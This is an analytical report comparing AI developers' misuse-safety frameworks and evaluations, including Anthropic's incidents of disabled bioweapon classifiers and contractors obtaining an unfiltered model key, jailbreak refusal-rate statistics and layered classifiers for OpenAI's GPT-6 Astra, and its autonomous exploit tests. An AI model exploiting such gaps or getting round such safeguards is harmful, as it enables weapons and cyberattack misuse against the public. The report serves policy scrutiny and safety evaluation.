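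The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on contractors whom Anthropic pays, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting switched off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons on the platforms these contractors used. It also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model, and the company concluded that one of these vendors would probably have hired such an attacker.

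To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses.

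Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search was thorough, but people read only what one model had selected, so Anthropic's conclusion depends on how much that model missed. Anthropic also saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its first Risk Report, in February, had not covered these platforms. The company therefore raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

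In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. In both incidents, people got around the safeguards without a jailbreak. Testing the public product with attacks would not have revealed either problem, even if the results had been perfect.

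For novel weapons, Anthropic's conclusion depends more on what the models cannot do. An outside group, MCNAIR, examined the public evidence for the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Most of that evidence came from exercises in which the model failed to give people expert-level ideas, strategic judgement or reliable technical guidance. MCNAIR noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A few specialists can recognise bad advice but may not discover the best way to use the model.

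Anthropic judged the risk of the most serious harms to be low, though higher than in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Trust had not requested an external review by the time the report appeared, but METR did review one section, on automated research. METR had found that the same section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration in AI progress below twofold, the level that counts as crossing. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's review did not give the sections on weapons this kind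 of scrutiny.

### One model sold as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic can assess the model's abilities once, because both products use the same model, with the same information about pathogens and software flaws. It also needs to assess the security of the model's weights only once, since a thief who stole them could use the model without either product's safeguards. In the treasure hunt example, one trial of the stripped-down chatbot would be enough for both products, but each finished product would need its own trial.

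The likelihood of misuse differs between Fable and Mythos. Since version 2.0, Anthropic has distinguished between products for the public, which had to withstand intensive attempts to get past their safeguards, and access for trusted users, where vetting and monitoring could partly replace those safeguards. On that reasoning, the main evidence for Fable is how hard it is to jailbreak, and for Mythos it is how well Anthropic chooses and monitors its customers. In 2024, the company planned to judge such customers by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. Customer vetting and monitoring need their own test, because a low jailbreak rate for Fable would not reveal a dishonest Mythos customer. The contractor incidents show this need, since they also involved people using models without the usual filters, and the vendors' vetting was weak.

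Anthropic (2026) reported in September that only one of the misuse cases it described, a case of illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The cases predate the November pair and include only activity that the company detected.

### Several models, tools and other developers

The day after releasing the pair, Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Yet Anthropic had concluded in the Mythos 5.2 system card that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes external review, so its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should be externally reviewed.

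Anthropic's assessment of misuse across models is more limited. A Risk Report covers all the company's public models and gives an overall assessment, but Anthropic analyses each model separately or groups similar ones under one argument to avoid repetition. Grouping models does not require the company to test what a person could achieve by giving different parts of a task to different models. A report must include an unreleased model only if it poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research, so greater ability in biology alone would not require its inclusion.

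The industry recommendations for weapons refer to harm through "product surfaces", the apps and interfaces through which people use a model. These can include tools that the product provides. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products. The policy does not specifically require testing a model with tools that an attacker supplies, such as specialised scientific software.

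Anthropic considers other developers' models mainly as competition. If it believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and defends its own work by citing the risk from other developers, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs. If that comparison is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

The comparison Anthropic requires treats each company's contribution separately, although Anthropic writes that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It leaves out the possibility that one company's model could supply a step that another's refuses to provide. The recommended argument about known weapons could still cover this case. It requires a developer to show that its products will not make a person significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and someone who gets one decisive step from Claude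 and the rest elsewhere has become more likely to cause one. Whether a Risk Report covers that person depends on how it defines the threat model.

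## Google DeepMind's framework and those of other developers

Google DeepMind still uses the kind of threshold that Anthropic has moved away from. When one of its models reaches a defined level of ability, the company must assess and reduce the risk. It may release the model to the public only after someone inside Google accepts the remaining risk. The company published its first framework in May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026.

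### Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. Three of these levels concern misuse: one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, one for cyberattacks, and an exploratory one for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

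Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in a later update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that these should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. There are only two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to get around human oversight, which is not a form of misuse. Cyberattacks have no lower level yet.

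Google DeepMind calls its critical level for weapons "CBRN uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if, in attack scenarios the company has worked out, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with similar people who have no generative AI.

In Google DeepMind's framework, "severe scale" could refer either to the harm an attack would cause or to the increase in expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 20,000 people from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Expected harm then rises by 20 deaths a year. The model has crossed the threshold under the first reading, but perhaps not under the second. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm.

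The tracked level for CBRN weapons concerns the same people and kind of scenario as the critical level, but with "significant" in place of "severe". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the lower levels but objects that the company does not explain how the two terms differ in practice. The difference matters because only models at the critical level require a safety case and have a recommended level of security against theft.

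That recommendation is "Security Level 2+", the second of RAND's five levels plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from help with such weapons probably could not steal a model from a well-protected company. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences to limit the damage from a stolen model and thinks stricter security would harm innovation too much.

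### Early-warning tests and the approval step

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before the first external release of a new frontier model. Testers give the model suitable tools, supporting software and computing time so that they measure the systems people are likely to build with it as well as the model itself. They compare the results with an alert threshold that the company sets slightly below each critical level. The gap allows for progress before the next full assessment. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lacks a similar safety buffer.

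If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If they decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also allows the company to respond to a warning by moving the threshold that triggered it. An updated version of the model needs another full assessment only if its abilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

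Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, staff build safeguards, test them against attacks and assess the residual risk. They also write a safety case. Google DeepMind lists several considerations for this argument:

- how well the safeguards work
- how widely the company will release the model
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and with what results
- what other companies' public models can do and how well protected they are

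Google DeepMind publishes its findings on individual models in safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. For a more recent model, Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan measured a 5.7% success rate for attacks on the safeguards. The argument needs this kind of evidence because it relates directly to how well the safeguards work. But the framework sets no maximum rate, so someone must weigh the figure against other considerations to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

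When Google DeepMind compares its model with those of other companies, it may conclude that release adds little risk because a rival's public model is at the same level and has weaker protection. Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when this comparison has affected a decision, and neither does OpenAI for its routine comparisons.

Final approval comes from "the appropriate governance function", which Google DeepMind does not identify. According to the GovAI researcher's critique, readers cannot tell who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The company also does not specify when it will involve outside experts. It aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

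The company may skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the same unnamed function accepts the risk. It requires no special safeguards against misuse for use by Google's own employees, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta rewrote its policy in April 2026 and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, and xAI (2026) issued its current policy on 30 June. The entries below for Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

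| Company | Threshold | Elicitation | Safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | A version without refusals, with tools, agent software and a generous computing budget; extra training if outsiders will be able to retrain the model | Refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access, which must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
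| xAI | Risk tiers, with no published values | A list of possible test methods, with no required level of effort | Refusal training, standing instructions to the model, filters and restricted features | No named person or body |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from low to critical, described in words | Extra training, better prompts, tools and groups of agents, scaled to an attacker's likely resources | Refusals, monitoring and phased release, which must reduce the risk to low or medium | A central review before release |
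| Amazon | "Critical Capability Thresholds" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | A commitment to bring out full capabilities | "Appropriate safeguards", which the development team applies | Unspecified provisions for accountability |

xAI's policy has become less exact. In the version of December 2025, xAI (2025) announced "quantitative thresholds" for its two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The June version refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no numbers for any of them. xAI also writes that frontier models with suitable software can already provide "meaningful uplift" at several stages of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to running the operation. Under OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework, such a finding would lead to a comparison with a published description of a dangerous capability. A reader of xAI's policy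 cannot tell what it leads to.

xAI guards against misuse by looking for bottlenecks, the steps in a plan where an attacker is most likely to get stuck, and building several layers of safeguards around them. This concentrates protection where it should help most, but it works less well if the attacker can get past the bottleneck with another company's model and needs xAI's model, Grok, only for the easier steps. xAI makes individual staff members responsible for particular risks, but does not state who approves a release.

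Microsoft first gives its most advanced models a quick screening on general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this at four points from early training to release, and at least every six months after that. Only models that show frontier-level ability get a deeper assessment of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft chose general skills because it considers them the most useful early warning at present, but it intends to move towards direct tests.

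The screening saves effort on small, efficient models that are unlikely to be dangerous, but it could miss specialised ones. A model that is excellent at a single biological task could do badly at planning and general reasoning, so the screening would not flag it, even though it might provide a capability that an attacker with a stronger general model lacked.

In the deeper assessment, Microsoft rates a model high for CBRN weapons if it gives meaningful help to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science degree, in making a known weapon. Helping an expert develop a new weapon also counts as high, according to extracts reproduced by METR. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot. The people who decide whether to involve outside evaluators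 must be independent of the team that built the model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process that checks, before release, whether teams have addressed the risks.

Amazon's policy is closest to Anthropic's original if-then commitments. METR found conditions for stopping a release in Amazon's policy but none for stopping development.

### Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a threat

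In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. The lower ratings, high and moderate, depended on how much the model helped. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main standard for both the high and critical ratings.

Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a model that substantially contributes as "a material factor". The difference matters most when a person needs several tools. In the treasure hunt, a newcomer needs both a chatbot that solves ciphers and a program that recognises street corners. If three companies sell chatbots that solve the ciphers, each can truthfully say that its own chatbot does not uniquely enable anyone to find the prize. If several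 programs also recognise street corners, their makers can say the same, even though anyone who buys one product of each kind can find the prize.

Under the new standard, each of these products that a winner used would be a material factor. Meta's current wording can therefore cover a model that supplies one of several necessary parts, even though such a model could easily have passed the old test. Deciding how much help makes a model "material" still requires judgement.

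Meta's framework still uses the word "uniquely" in one part of its critical threshold, where it affects development more than release. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, even before release. It is also critical if releasing it could uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. A model that supplies only one of several things needed for the scenario would probably not meet this second condition, but could still be rated high. Meta would then have to reduce its risk to moderate before releasing it, but could continue developing it without first showing that catastrophic risks were acceptable.

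Meta softened its response in the same revision. The instruction for a critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". More models can now count as dangerous, but a dangerous rating no longer leads to an outright prohibition. Meta followed the new procedure in July, releasing Muse Spark 1.1 with safeguards. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, it could not rule out a high rating in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology before adding them. By October, Meta had introduced a newer model family, Muse Wonder, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026).

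Some of Meta's tests have exact thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model first attempts simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. This threshold is cautious because a model that succeeded on only 13% of independent tries would solve about three quarters of the puzzles within ten tries. Meta treats a model that reaches 75% in any category as high-risk until it has faced harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms.

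Meta's pass mark for biological safeguards looks less cautious. It requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of attacks. A model could meet the second figure while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. Meta says it may demand more where the risk is greater, and promises strong evidence that safeguards withstand attack. Still, because Meta publishes a number, outsiders can argue that it is too low, which readers of Google DeepMind's or xAI's framework cannot do.

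The same two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk rating before safeguards and decide on release afterwards. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who must approve any deployment. The policy makes clear who is responsible, but it does not assign risk assessment and release approval to different people.

### Companies with weaker policies or none

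METR compared twelve published policies in December 2025 by checking each for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, and the exceptions were Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Seven committed to bringing out a model's full abilities in tests. The policies of xAI, Magic, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not, so a model tested under one of them could appear safe because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities.

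This method detects missing elements but does not measure how demanding a policy is. Cohere's policy counted as one of the twelve, although it deals mainly with harms such as malware, sexual exploitation of children and unlawful discrimination. Stelling and colleagues graded the content, and their median score of 18% suggests that a policy can contain most of the elements and still commit a company to little. Both comparisons predate the current policies of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, so neither can show whether the 2026 revisions improved those policies.

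None of the twelve companies was Chinese. Besides Zhipu AI, the companies without a policy included DeepSeek, whose open-weight models people use around the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models and found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral AI of France had no policy either. A company without a policy may still run safety tests, but outsiders have no published threshold against which to judge its releases.

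The missing policy matters more for models with open weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can improve a weak classifier or close a suspicious account after release. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do neither, and those people can train the model to stop refusing. The assessment before release is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

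Meta's framework takes this into account. If Meta plans to publish a model's weights, its testers must give the model extra training in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do, and must assume that attackers can retrain it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the same standards apply to open and closed releases. The requirements for open releases have become less important for Meta's own products, because it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. *Life After Llama* describes this change of strategy as a significant loss for developers who had built on Meta's earlier open models. Google DeepMind allows itself more discretion than Meta, since it can accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

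Companies without policies also influence the decisions of companies that have them. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the open-weight models already available. When another company releases a capable, poorly protected open-weight model, Microsoft, like Google DeepMind, therefore has a reason to regard its own releases as less risky. This reasoning holds if an attacker would use one model or the other, but not if the attacker would use both.

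### What the policies count as one model

Google DeepMind treats all versions of a model that come mainly from the same original training run as one model. It assesses that model with the tools and software an outsider might add. In the framework's section on AI research, the company expects faster progress to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It does not apply this reasoning to weapons or cyberattacks, where an attacker could also combine several models.

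Its test for weapons could not easily reveal such a combination, because it compares people who have one model with people who have none.

xAI states that its evaluations focus on "individual model behaviors", while the threshold in Amazon's policy applies to "an Amazon frontier model". Microsoft's testers may use several agents together and connect a model to whatever tools make it most dangerous. That could include another company's model, but Microsoft does not require it.

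Meta has tested Muse Spark Contemplating, a product that coordinates several agents while it works on an answer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that it has the same risk thresholds as the ordinary Muse Spark. All the agents belong to one system that Meta built and controls, so the result does not cover an attacker who adds a model from elsewhere.

Meta writes in one sentence of its framework that its testers "may additionally explore" how risks could arise in combination with other models through task decomposition (splitting a task into parts). The test is optional, and Meta does not explain which other models it would include or how a dangerous result would affect the rating.

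An uplift study, as Meta defines it, is another way to find out. The comparison group may use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If the group given Meta's new model may also use those models, the study measures what the new one adds to everything else an attacker could have. In the town, one group of newcomers would get the program that recognises street corners, and the other would get both that program and the chatbot. The company would then see the effect of the combination, which its first trial missed.

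## GPT-6 Astra: assessing a model for cyberattack capability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. OpenAI published detailed evidence of what Astra can do, and outside testers have added to it. There is less public evidence that the safeguards are strong enough.

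### The two conditions for a Critical rating

OpenAI based its August warning on several days of test results and expert assessments, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

A model is Critical if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

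An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to take control of software or make it misbehave. Hardened systems have extra layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to break in. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about.

### A perfect score on old flaws

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the fix, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any of its five attempts lets it run code of its choice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

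OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was being tested on, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

The company therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

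noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's score on the fresh set at 39.0% and treats the distance from 100% as a measure of how little the old benchmark can still reveal. Part of that distance may come from the scoring. OpenAI describes the fresh result as a rate of running code, whereas the public benchmark gives partial credit and counts the best of five attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every single attempt, it would succeed at least once in five about 92% of the time. OpenAI also notes that it ran Astra with the access it gives to vetted defenders. That configuration still refuses some requests, and any refusals during the test would have lowered the score.

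Other tests also show a large improvement. Astra solved 42.4% of the 869 known flaws in ExploitGym, which gives no partial credit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In an internal test with 22 targets, nearly all containing zero-days, Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. This test is more relevant to the Critical threshold than ExploitBench is, because the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has described yet.

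### Tests on real software

OpenAI's security experts then tested Astra on two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that got past the browser's main containment. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws and build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the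 flaws to the products' makers and withheld the product names and methods.

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system and a modern mobile device. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, neither model solved any in the top difficulty group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one browser attack, the testers had switched off a layer of protection that an attacker would normally also have to break.

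Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI gave Astra many helpers and more than a day on a single target, and a shorter or smaller test might have missed the same ability. The targets also differed. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes success on one browser and one operating system, and it did not publish a count that would amount to "many". The Critical rating was therefore a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. It was also the cautious choice, because a lower rating would have required fewer safeguards.

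### The Zero Energy range

Stronger outside evidence came three months after the release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can safely attack in tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency.

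The hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network. Its designers analysed likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no deliberate route in, so a model must find its own, according to the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released in November, completed all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of its runs.

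The quickest GPT-6.2 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

This test comes close to meeting the second condition for a Critical rating, because the models carried out a whole attack on a well-protected network by a route that nobody had prepared. It also directly supports OpenAI's September decision, because OpenAI had rated one of the models that succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were 78%, twelve straight successes would occur only about one time in twenty.

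A real company would be harder to attack in at least one respect. Thesis9 points out that the simulated network had no security team to notice the intrusion and respond. Irregular's results suggest that defenders would matter, because Astra succeeded in only 52% of its tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A setup error in the simulation also gave the model a head start.

The testers had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results do not represent performance in public use. Zero Energy measures what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model, or after getting past every safeguard.

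### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it considered whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers as a second layer of protection. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether an answer is dangerous and can block it. In higher-risk cases, other classifiers inspect Astra's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a separate check has finished. OpenAI also blocks users outside the programme for vetted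 defenders from running large-scale searches for flaws or building multi-step exploits, although honest security researchers do both.

Repeated attempts to build exploits can also trigger an automated review of the account, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then switch a risky account to stricter rules, under which Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI can also examine a longer period of the user's activity, restrict the account or close it.

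OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks are increasing.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI tested the first layer alone by removing the classifiers and account checks and trying a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later published results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it released on 22 September and rated High for cybersecurity.

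If a model refuses a proportion *r* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − *r*¹⁰. For Astra, that is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%.

| Model | Refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks | Chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | over 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 74% |
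| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 59% |

Astra's last figure matches GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate only by coincidence. Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but without other safeguards, a persistent attacker would still be more likely than not to get at least one request past its refusals within ten tries. OpenAI's 95% confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, which puts the attacker's chance of success within ten tries between 44% and 71%.

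Real attempts are not independent. The 91.5% is an average over many prompts, some of which may work almost every time while others never do. An attacker would gain nothing by repeating a useless prompt ten times, but could keep using a reliable one. Attackers also learn from each refusal, which could make later attempts more successful.

OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt their approach over a conversation. OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt within a set budget. Astra did better than earlier models. This test is better evidence of how well Astra would resist a determined attacker than the fixed prompts are.

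The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also needs some caution. The attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. For half of the prompts, OpenAI used an attacker whose work had not contributed to Astra's training data. That half is harder to pass by memorising particular tricks, but the other half may resemble jailbreaks Astra had already learned to refuse.

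In the public product, a prompt that gets past the refusals still has to get past the classifiers. If the classifiers caught nine out of ten of the remaining unsafe answers, the failure rate per attempt would fall from 8.5% to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall from 59% to about 8%. The nine-in-ten figure is invented and assumes that the layers fail independently. A disguise that gets a request past Astra's refusals could also get it past a classifier.

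Account checks should make long series of attempts harder, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts.

### Restricted access for defenders

Three days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, into two tiers for its existing models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards around the model. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version that answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, and the Blue version 2%.

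OpenAI released Astra more cautiously, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users generally over the next few days. Ordinary users could get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but not with creating exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and Daybreak Blue was to follow.

Astra completes far more requests for some tasks through Blue than with ordinary access. For requests to build an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, completion rose from 2.4% to 92%. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to repair first. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But even through Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests that OpenAI had used to test GPT-5.6-Cyber, so approved users do not get everything the model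 can do.

An attacker could therefore gain more from getting into a trusted account than from finding a jailbreak. OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts in its threat model, requires individual Blue members to turn on stronger account security, and keeps monitoring them. It has not published a measure of how often its vetting would admit a dishonest applicant.

### Was the risk "sufficiently" minimised?

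OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its leadership concluded this for the public launch after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which had an internal Safeguards Report. The public system card summarizes that report but omits details that could help attackers.

The best evidence in the summary comes from attacks on Astra and its safeguards together. OpenAI's testers retried old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched automatically for new ones. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialised chip) just to run the model under attack. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench.

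The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards, and they had more information than a customer would about which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which were based on how many prohibited tasks a jailbreak unlocked and how much it weakened the model's abilities. OpenAI's own testers may have found more because they had better access, or because some of their jailbreaks would not have met those criteria.

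This is substantial evidence that attacking Astra takes more effort than attacking GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not provide an estimate of the remaining risk, and OpenAI has not published a failure rate that would have stopped the release. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI also said that a new round of attacks on the safeguards was still in progress. It had good reason to keep testing, since people keep inventing jailbreaks, but it announced its conclusion before reporting that round's results.

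Outsiders can check the claims about Astra's abilities better than the claims about its safeguards. Irregular and the AI Security Institute tested the abilities on their own targets. An ordinary researcher can obtain the public benchmarks, but the safeguards should prevent them from fully repeating OpenAI's tests. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the finished product, as Gray Swan does for chemical weapons. That would reveal some failures, but not how quickly OpenAI detects someone misusing the model through several accounts, or whether the Safety Advisory Group had doubts. Finding that out requires company records and the confidential report.

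### The attacker's other tools

In its threat model, OpenAI recognises that a person can combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful, and it assesses risk across a whole operation rather than a single conversation. That would include an attacker who uses Astra for one part of the work and another company's model for the rest.

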